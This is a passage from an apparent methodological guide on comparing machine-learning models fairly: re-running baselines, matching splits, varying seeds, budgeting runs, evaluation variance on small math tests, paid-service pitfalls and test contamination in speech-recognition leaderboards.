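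The argument for re-running the baseline is that only a re-run removes the protocol differences. Two teams may have used different data even if they name the same dataset. Intharah and colleagues list 192 datasets whose sizes are reported in at least two papers, and for 90 of them the reported sizes differ. The "thyroid" dataset, for instance, has 7,200 examples in five papers and 720 in four.

Readers can't always tell when a score has been copied from an earlier paper. The 2021 paper on EMDO, a variant of SMOTE, has six columns of results that exactly match those in another group's earlier paper on all nine datasets the two share. The EMDO paper mentions using the same datasets but doesn't mention copying the results. Two papers from one group, on the methods MC-CCR and MC-RBO, give SMOTE scores that are identical to two decimals on all 20 datasets. Both also give a ratio of 1.17 between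 the class sizes of one dataset, which no definition of the ratio produces. Reusing results can be a sensible way to save computation, but a reader who doesn't know about it may take the matching scores for two independent measurements.

The best solution is to print both scores, as in this invented example:

| Model | Error on the test set | Runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 4.1% | 10 | Own training |
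| Older model, re-run | 4.6% | 10 | Own training |
| Older model, published | 4.4% | 1 | The older model's paper |

The re-run shows how the two recipes compare under equal conditions, and comparing it with the published score shows whether the team trained the baseline well. In the paper, the team should explain the 0.2-point gap between the older model's two scores or state that it could not explain it. A re-run that clearly beats the published score suggests that the original baseline was weak, as the 2020 Transformer was on the Long Range Arena.

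### The procedure

1. **Choose the closest competitor.** This is the model that would do most damage to the claim if it turned out to be equally good.
2. **Reproduce its published score first.** Use the original code, settings and split before changing anything.
3. **Store the splits as files.** Give each file a checksum, a short code computed from its contents, so that anyone can check for changes.
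4. **Use one pipeline.** Both models get their data from the same program, and another shared program scores their answers.
5. **Give both models the same tuning budget.** Try equally many settings for each, over comparably wide ranges.
6. **Fix the selection rule in advance.** Choose settings and stopping points by validation score only.
7. **Pair the runs by split.** Train both models on every split and subtract their scores before averaging.
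8. **Publish every run.** Include the failed ones, with their settings and seeds.

The closest competitor may be a simple method rather than the latest model. In SMOTE research, simple alternatives include giving the rare class more weight during training and lowering the threshold at which a classifier predicts that class. Only one of the 71 studies compared its method with plain class weighting, and only three compared theirs with a moved threshold. Intharah and colleagues ran such a comparison with two strong classifiers, random forests and gradient boosting. A tuned threshold without artificial examples beat SMOTE by a median of about 0.04 on G-mean, the field's most common measure, which combines the share of each class that the classifier gets right.

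Giving both models the same number of tuning runs doesn't guarantee that they are tuned equally well. The new model's developers have usually tried many versions informally before the official search begins, while the baseline starts with settings that suited a different set-up. It helps to count the informal trials and to include the published settings in the baseline's search. The ratio of 294 to 2 shows how much the number of settings tried can matter. If every setting were equally good and a team chose by test score, the best of 294 would be expected to score about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of two 0.56. Similar settings tend to give similar scores, so the real advantage would be smaller.

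Writing down the selection rule beforehand makes it harder to adjust the rule to fit the results. In the SMOTE audit, the only study that registered its protocol in advance was also the only one that reported no advantage over simple baselines. One case is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if flexible rules produce some of the reported wins.

Pairing splits helps most. Sharing seeds as well is less certain to help, as the speech examples showed, but *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found that in an economic simulation, results with the same seed were often positively correlated, so pairing them made comparisons more precise. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing whenever in doubt, saying it doesn't hurt, though it can slightly widen the margin of error when there are few runs. With ten runs per model, the *t*-multiplier is 2.26 for paired scores and 2.10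 for unpaired ones, so pairing uncorrelated scores widens the margin by about 8%.

Publishing every run lets readers do these calculations themselves. Only 24 of the 71 studies in the SMOTE audit gave standard deviations.

### A split that changed between two releases

Teams can lose a matched split without noticing. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, compared two releases of Ru-Jev, a Russian-language model that chooses an answer from a list of options. On one of its thirteen tasks, judging whether a sentence is acceptable Russian, the older release had an accuracy of 0.909 and the newer one 0.647, which looked like a serious decline.

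The cause was in the data preparation program, which seeded one random number generator at the start and used it for every task in turn. Each task's split therefore depended on how many random numbers the program had already used. For the newer release, Beskorovainyi had added alternative wordings for some answer options. Choosing among them used more random numbers, so every later task got a different split even though the seed was the same.

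As a result, the older release's training data included 90.3% of the new validation rows for the acceptability task and 89.4% of those for a reasoning task. Chance would produce about this much overlap, because the program put a tenth of the rows for each of these tasks into the validation set and the rest into the training set. About 90% of any newly drawn validation set will therefore be old training rows. On rows it had not trained on, the older release scored 0.650, almost the same as the newer one, so the newer release was not a step backwards.

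Beskorovainyi fixed this by giving each split its own random number generator, seeded from the task name, so that changes elsewhere in the program no longer affect the split. To test the fix, Beskorovainyi rebuilt the older release's data and confirmed that the validation rows of six unchanged tasks were identical to those in the earlier build. Another safeguard, which would have exposed the problem at once, is to compare the test rows directly with each model's training rows and print the overlap.

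Checksums did not catch a later mistake in the same project. Before retraining both recipes on a remote machine to measure seed variance, Beskorovainyi compared the training data there with a local copy. The checksums and row counts matched, but both copies were out of date and lacked some of the new wordings. The runs meant to repeat the newer recipe therefore trained on the wrong data. Counting the different option texts revealed the mistake, because one task had 120 of them instead of 198. A matching checksum shows only that two files are the same, so a team should also check for something that the latest change should have altered.

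The two releases also seemed to differ greatly at recognising toxic comments, with an accuracy of 0.722 for the older release and 0.954 for the newer one. The comments were the same, but the answer options came in five wordings, and the older release had been trained on only one of them. With that wording, it scored 0.961. A comparison of two models is therefore matched only if all their inputs are the same, including the wording of the answer options.

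### Which sources of chance to vary

Before starting the final runs, a team has to decide what should change from one run to the next. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the main sources of variation on five tasks: classifying small images, marking objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting whether a protein fragment binds to an immune molecule. They varied each source 200 times while keeping everything else fixed. For tuning, they repeated the search 20 times with each of three search methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search.

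| What they varied | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Which items are in the training and test sets | The largest source |
| Initial weights | Usually less than half the variance from the choice of items |
| Order of the training items | About the same as initial weights |
| The tuning search | On average about the same as initial weights |

They also measured the variation from random augmentation and dropout. On the photograph task, runs still differed with every seed fixed, so they measured that remaining noise with another 200 runs.

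Their advice is to vary as many sources as possible at once. This may seem odd, because each added source makes single runs more variable. But as the formula for correlated runs showed, averaging can't remove luck that all the runs share. To measure the benefit, Bouthillier and colleagues tuned each model once and then trained it up to 100 times in three ways. They compared the precision of each average with that of ideal runs, which vary everything and repeat the tuning every time:

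| What changed between the 100 runs | Number of ideal runs with the same precision |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 2 at best |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except tuning | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

Each of the three faster methods took 21 hours for 100 runs, while 100 ideal runs took 1,070 hours. Varying everything except tuning therefore takes no longer than varying the initial weights alone. The wide range in the last row means that on some tasks the luck of a single tuning search still limits precision.

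Later studies support the finding that the choice of data matters more than the training seed. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) combined ten data seeds with ten model seeds and found that changing the data seed affected the test error much more than changing the model seed. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained an agent to operate websites by clicking and typing. For each of three tasks, they used three separately collected batches of training data and eight seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. The batch accounted for roughly a fifth on the two easier tasks and 48% on the hardest, although three batches give only a rough estimate.

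Another third to half of the variance in this study came from neither the batch nor the seed. In one example, the agent clicked correctly in 5% of test cases after one training run and in 86% after another with identical settings. Controlling the seeds would not have made a single run reliable. Sahu and Pandey also found that drawing subsets from one batch, instead of collecting new batches, halved the standard deviation and hid the complete failures. Random splits of one dataset may understate the variation between datasets in the same way.

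The ranking of the sources of variation is less certain than the advice to vary them all. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) found that varying one source while fixing the others can overstate or understate its importance, because the sources interact. Bouthillier and colleagues measured their sources this way, though they warned that the effects don't simply add up. The ranking also depends on the project, since retraining caused more variation than item sampling in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. A team that doesn't know which source is largest therefore has more reason to vary several.

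Running more than five splits may be an easy way to gain precision. By Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, any number of splits with 20% test data is worth at most a single test set five times as large, because the splits overlap. But more recently, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that 20 splits could be worth a test set about 11 times as large on real data. The benefit varied with the learning algorithm, and their measure includes only the noise from having a finite test set, not the variation from training.

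Keeping the training data fixed can also be reasonable. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) accepts this if everyone who uses the two methods will train on exactly the same data. The conclusion may then not hold on other data, since wrong labels and outliers harm some methods more than others.

### A budget of 40 runs

Suppose a team has enough compute for 40 training runs. It could give the new model and the baseline (its closest competitor) 10 tuning runs and 10 final runs each. The baseline's first tuning run should use the published settings, so that it is also a first attempt to reproduce the published score.

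Ten tuning runs are few. If the team picks settings at random, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of trying at least one from the best fifth of the settings it could pick, but only a 40% chance of trying one from the best twentieth. For a model with many sensitive settings, a narrower search around known good values may work better, as long as the team tunes both models the same way.

The team could instead use the same 40 runs to train many baselines once each. The table below compares the plans for the fake-speech detectors from the earlier example, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 points of EER. It assumes independent runs on one fixed split.

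| Plan for 40 runs | Final runs behind each gap | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, each with 10 tuning runs and 10 final runs | 10 against 10 | 0.23 |
| The new model with 10 and 10, plus 20 baselines once each | 10 against 1 | 0.59 |
| 40 models once each | 1 against 1 | 0.69 |

Only the matched plan could support a claim of a 0.30-point gap, and it has roughly a 70% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

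The 20 single runs are also hard to interpret. If all 20 baselines were exactly as good as the new model, the luckiest would be expected to score 0.47 points (1.87 standard deviations) better than its own average, and the new model would appear to lose. But the team has not tuned these baselines, so the new model might beat them all without being a better design. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, comparing single runs missed about 75% of real improvements and gave a false positive in about 10% of the cases where there was no improvement.

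Running many baselines once each can reveal a strong competitor that the team overlooked, and single runs are enough when the gaps between models are several times the noise. A team that wants a full results table can copy the other published scores, label them as copied, and save its own runs for the model closest to the new one.

If the 10 final runs use 10 random splits, the margin depends on how strongly the two models' scores are correlated across splits. If single runs still have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the test set is 20% of the data, Nadeau and Bengio's correction gives a margin of 0.21 points at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.47 at zero. Using several splits therefore doesn't always give a smaller margin than using one, but the result applies to more than one division of the data.

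Ten runs per model are enough to detect only fairly large differences. By the power formula given earlier, an 80% chance of detection requires a true difference of about 1.25 standard deviations. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained each of three image classifiers 50 times on each of three datasets and measured standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.69 points. With that much variation, the smallest difference ten runs per model could detect would range from about 0.16 to 0.86 points. Bouthillier and colleagues set a stricter standard, which is to show that the new model wins at least 75% of paired runs, with a 5% risk of error in either direction. They calculate that this takes 29 pairs. By their formula, ten pairs achieve the same error rates only if the new model's true win rate is about 92%.

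Huang also tried to get more precision from the same runs by adjusting statistically for each run's validation loss a third of the way through training. That early loss may show whether a run was lucky, so the adjustment can remove some of the variation between runs. With 50 runs per model, it narrowed the confidence interval in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 8.8%. With ten runs, it widened the interval in all nine, because ten runs are too few to estimate the adjustment. A team with a budget of 40 runs should leave it out.

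### When the re-run falls short

A re-run often scores below the published figure, and this may be due to chance alone. For the fake-speech detectors, the average of ten re-runs could differ from a single published run by up to 0.59 points even with the same recipe. If the published score was the best of several runs, the re-runs will tend to score lower.

One failed re-run is even weaker evidence. Sahu and Pandey concluded from 0 successes in 14 tries that no amount of training would teach their agent a certain click. They withdrew that conclusion after repeating one of their training methods with five seeds, when the agent made the click in 0% to 86% of test cases, with an average of 53%.

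If the shortfall is larger than chance can explain, the data is a good place to start. The team should compare the number of items and the size of each class with the published description, and check that the model beats a program that always gives the most common answer. Beskorovainyi discovered late that the source of the acceptability task marks missing labels as −1, and that the data program had changed these to "unacceptable" for 2,788 sentences. The accuracies of 0.909, 0.647 and 0.650 all include some of these rows. Without them, the newer release scored 0.689, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.737.

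If the original team released its trained weights, running them through the new pipeline helps narrow down the cause of a mismatch. If the weights reach the published score, the data and scoring are probably right and the problem is in the training. If they don't, the data or the scoring differs. Hardware or software may also be the cause, since Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different GPU models and PyTorch versions, and had problems after driver updates. They tested their own programs by running each of five seeds five times and by interrupting and resuming the training, which uncovered many bugs.

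If a re-run fails to reproduce the published score, the original authors may know why. They can help most when asked precise questions, such as which files were in the test set, how many runs they trained, how they chose the reported one, and which version of the code they used. It also helps to send them the re-run's full settings and training log.

Some published scores will still not reproduce. Intharah and colleagues rebuilt five methods that had no usable public code, following the descriptions in the papers. Two reached the published numbers, one came close and two did not. Even a careful re-run can therefore fall short, because a paper may leave out a detail that matters.

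If the gap between the re-run baseline and the published score remains unexplained, the team should report both figures, along with what it checked and what the authors replied. If the new model clearly beats both, the gap hardly affects the conclusion. If it beats only the re-run, the team can claim an improvement in its own set-up but not over the published result.

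## When the other model cannot be retrained

For a large language model, every extra training run costs a full training budget, and outsiders rarely know exactly what data the developer used. A team comparing its own model with such a rival can at best score the finished rival again. How much it can match depends on what the developer has made available:

| Available | What the team can match | What remains unknown |
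|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | Test items, prompts, scoring code, hardware, number of repeated evaluations | How the score would vary with retraining, and usually the training data |
| Paid access only | Test items, prompts and scoring code | The same, plus the exact version behind the service and any processing around it |
| A published score only | The stated test version and settings, which the team can adopt for its own model | The same, plus the rival's individual answers and often the noise in its score |

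### What developers of large models do

Re-scoring finished models is feasible but uncommon. *The novelty exposed*, the November 2026 review of 40 reports on open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights), counted four practices:

| Practice | Reports, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Took some or all comparison scores from other reports | 22 |
| Scored every comparison model again in one set-up | 8 |
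| Included an evaluation by a third party | 8 |
| Stated more than one training run, or a spread across runs | 4 |

None of the 26 reports from 2024 or later is in the last row. Of the 22 reports with copied scores, 18 mixed them with scores from other sources.

The documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library, a large collection of model code, links to 64 papers that name a model, date from 2020 or later and cover more than a single component. The reviewed reports are 40 of these, drawn at random and stratified by year. Two language models from different companies answered the same questions about each report and gave a quotation for every answer. A program checked that the quotations were real, and a third language model settled disagreements.

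No human has checked the answers, and the first two models disagreed about copied scores in 7 of the 40 reports, so the count of 22 could be off by a few. The review also left out the 80 model designs in the library whose documentation links to no paper. Those are the least documented, so the sample probably makes the field look more careful than it is.

### Evaluation seeds on small mathematics tests

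A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each next word at random from the probable ones. The evaluation seed fixes these random choices, so running the benchmark with several seeds shows how much a trained model's score varies, without retraining it.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, scored nine open-weight models with 20 evaluation seeds each. Their tests included AIME'24, which has only 30 competition problems, and AMC'23, which has only 40, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 points on AMC'23.

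"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper figure is too high for a standard deviation. AIME'24 has 30 problems, and if a model's answers to them are independent, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points. The largest value for AIME'24 in the paper's main results is 8.9. The 15 points are more likely the difference between the best and worst seeds. Even with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, two single evaluations of the same model can differ by 13 points by chance.

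Other settings also moved the scores:

| What changed | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how often the program picks less probable words | 15 points |
| Top-p, which controls how many of the less probable words it may pick from | 8 points |
| The computers, with the same model on five clusters | 8 points on AIME'24 |
| The evaluation software | 4.5 points on AIME'24 |

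Chance probably explains part of the last two effects. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds, its ten-seed averages on five identical clusters would typically span about 4 points. The comparison of evaluation software used only three seeds, and the second of the two models tested scored 26.6% with both programs.

Published settings differ. Some developers allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), while others allowed only 3,000, which cuts off long solutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, because a shared value may suit one model better than another. A team that does this should choose the values using problems outside the test, as it would choose hyperparameters using validation data.

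### What happened to the claimed gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues then scored many published models in one set-up, with ten seeds on the small tests. Several of the models started from the same released weights, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and their developers had trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. AIME'25 is the following year's competition. The scores are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt, with standard deviations:

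| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME and two other tests. In the common set-up, its models were no better than the starting model. The choice of seeds is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the paper averaged its scores over 32 answers per problem. A difference in set-up, perhaps in how the paper scored the starting model, is more plausible.

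Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved reliably, and they count STILL-3 among the models with no significant gain. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME'24 exceeds the 95% margin of about 5 implied by the standard deviations, but that margin covers only randomness in the answers to those 30 problems. On the next year's 30 problems, STILL-3's lead was 1.7 points, while DeepScaleR's fell only from 8.3 to 8.0. They interpret shrinking gains as overfitting to the older test. Item sampling error could also explain them, since 30 problems are a small sample of those that could appear in the competition.

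Other gains held up well. OpenThinker, which learned from a stronger model's written-out solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the general-purpose model it started from.

Repeating an evaluation takes little compute compared with training, but of the 628 papers Anand (2026) checked in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, fewer than one in four state whether the evaluation ran more than once.

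### Models behind a paid service

Repeating an evaluation through a paid service can go wrong in ways that don't arise with downloaded weights. Anand had nine language models grade other models' answers from 0 to 5, and requested every grade three times to see how much it varied. The grades appeared not to vary because the gateway that passed on the requests had stored the first replies and returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeats. Anand noticed because each reply carries an identifier.

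In the same project, some judges returned empty replies because the length limit was large enough for a grade but not for the reasoning these models produce first. In a comparison of paid models, a scoring program could count empty replies as wrong answers or silently drop them from the average.

A team using a paid service should turn off the use of stored replies, count empty replies, and record the model version, time and reply identifier for every request. The results table should also include the date, since the provider may replace the model.

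Speed is harder to compare than accuracy. The Decoder's *Open ASR leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models* points out that upload times distort the speed figures for paid services. The leaderboard's tables leave the speed column blank for these services.

### One scoring set-up for speech recognisers

The Open ASR Leaderboard gives speech researchers a common evaluation that no single developer controls. Srivastav and colleagues list 86 systems as of March 2026, 74 of them open and the rest available only as paid services. The main English ranking averages word error rates (WERs) over eight test sets, including audiobooks, meetings, talks and company earnings calls. The organisers cut the recordings into clips of at most 30 seconds, with a few exceptions, and normalise every transcript with the same program.

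To add a model, a developer submits evaluation scripts and the model's scores. The organisers run the scripts before updating the ranking. The paper's tables give only the results in the common set-up, so readers can't see how far the developers' own figures differed.

A developer's published WER may differ from the leaderboard's even when both name the same dataset, because the recordings may differ as well as the normalisation. For example, the leaderboard's short-clip ranking uses a 5-hour subset of Earnings22, a collection of earnings calls, while its long-recording test uses 119 hours. A team should therefore take both models' scores from the leaderboard, or score its own model with the leaderboard's public scripts. Comparing a leaderboard score with a WER computed any other way has the same problems as using a copied baseline.

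Leaderboard scores also need a date. RevAI Fusion, a paid service, had a WER of 5.04% on long recordings in an earlier edition, according to The Decoder, and 9.54% in the March 2026 paper. The organisers probably changed the test recordings, because the WER of ElevenLabs' service also rose, from 4.33% to 7.32%, even though the later score was for a newer version.

The ranking depends on the task as well:

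| Model | Average WER, short clips | Average WER, long recordings |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 11.2% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% |

Canary Qwen leads by 1.8 points on short clips but does not lead on long recordings. Even within the short-clip ranking, the model with the better average often has mixed results across test sets. Oh compared pairs of leading models on the leaderboard and found that in about 35% of pairs, the model with the better average won on 60% or fewer of the test sets.

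### When the test is familiar to the model

Scoring all models in one set-up doesn't make the comparison fair if some of them were trained on the test data. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pile, a public text collection used to train many language models, contains the text of 6,873 of the 11,126 validation and test recordings in LibriSpeech. They overlap because both use free e-books from Project Gutenberg. Many newer speech recognisers contain a language model, which may therefore have been trained on the correct transcripts.

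To measure the effect, Tseng and colleagues trained language models with and without books containing test sentences, then built speech recognisers on these models. On the cleaner test set, including the books lowered the WER for leaked sentences from 3.94% to 3.50%, but the WER for the other sentences also fell, from 3.96% to 3.61%, so familiarity with the text probably contributed little. The recognisers still assigned higher probabilities to the leaked sentences. When building the recognisers, the researchers trained only a small layer connecting the speech and language parts, so a recogniser trained on the test recordings themselves might benefit more.

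Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, found a larger effect by using mistakes in the test. Roughly 3% of words are wrong in the reference transcripts for VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings. For example, the transcripts often leave out an audible "thank you" before "Mr President". A system that transcribes what the speaker said scores worse there than one that repeats the mistake.

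Of eleven open models, the six with the lowest word error rates (WERs) on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) repeated 18% to 30% of the mistakes in the reference transcripts. The models with WERs of 6.5% or more repeated at most 10%. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, repeating 30% of the mistakes instead of 10% lowers the WER by about 0.6 points, which is most of the 0.7-point gap between the two groups. Models that repeated fewer mistakes gained less.

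Lebryk and colleagues also silenced numbers in the recordings. On LibriSpeech, the worst-affected models still produced the exact missing number in up to about 40% of cases. Several models did this less often on recordings made after their training. Adding a few seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip made several models transcribe the clip more faithfully, which suggests that they respond to the sound of the benchmark's recordings.

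The cause is still unclear. The developers may have trained on test data, or they may have repeatedly chosen the version with the best benchmark score. Some test speakers also appear in VoxPopuli's training data, but the models repeated mistakes about as often for the other test speakers.

In response, the leaderboard's maintainers added about 30 hours of private test recordings from two data companies, as described in Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). Developers can't train on these recordings directly, but they may have access to similar data from the same companies, so the default average leaves the recordings out. Users can include them and see how the ranking changes. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that the leaderboard now also shows how often each model repeats VoxPopuli's mistakes.

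### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a method

A checkpoint is one saved set of trained weights, so evaluating it with even 20 seeds can't show how a second training run would have turned out. The Greek study shows that results can differ a lot between training runs.

Someone choosing between two released speech recognisers is comparing those particular checkpoints, so testing one checkpoint of each is enough to show which makes fewer errors, provided the test is large enough. If the models may have been trained on the public test data, the buyer can record new material and score both models on it. A few hours of a company's own calls may be more useful for making the choice than any public ranking.

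Testing on new recordings still doesn't support a claim about a method, because the two checkpoints differ in training data, size, tuning and luck. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested individual released models, so their scores can't show that the Open-RS recipe would fail again if someone repeated the training. Their results are better evidence about the general approach, because several teams applied reinforcement learning to the same starting model and most gained little.

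Reports on large models often make claims about methods without suitable evidence. *The novelty exposed* reviewed 40 reports and found 73 claims of a new architecture or training technique. For 19 of these claims, the developers had compared models with and without the change while keeping size and data the same. For 20, the comparison changed other things as well, and for 34 there was no comparison. A change may be useless even in a successful model. The review cites an experiment that tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in one shared implementation and found that most brought no improvement.

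Developers who can't afford to train a full-size model twice can train two smaller ones, one with the new part and one without, using several seeds for each. This tests whether the new part helps, though the result may not hold at full size. If they skip this test, they can still report that their model made fewer errors than another named model on a named set of recordings, and say that each model came from a single training run.
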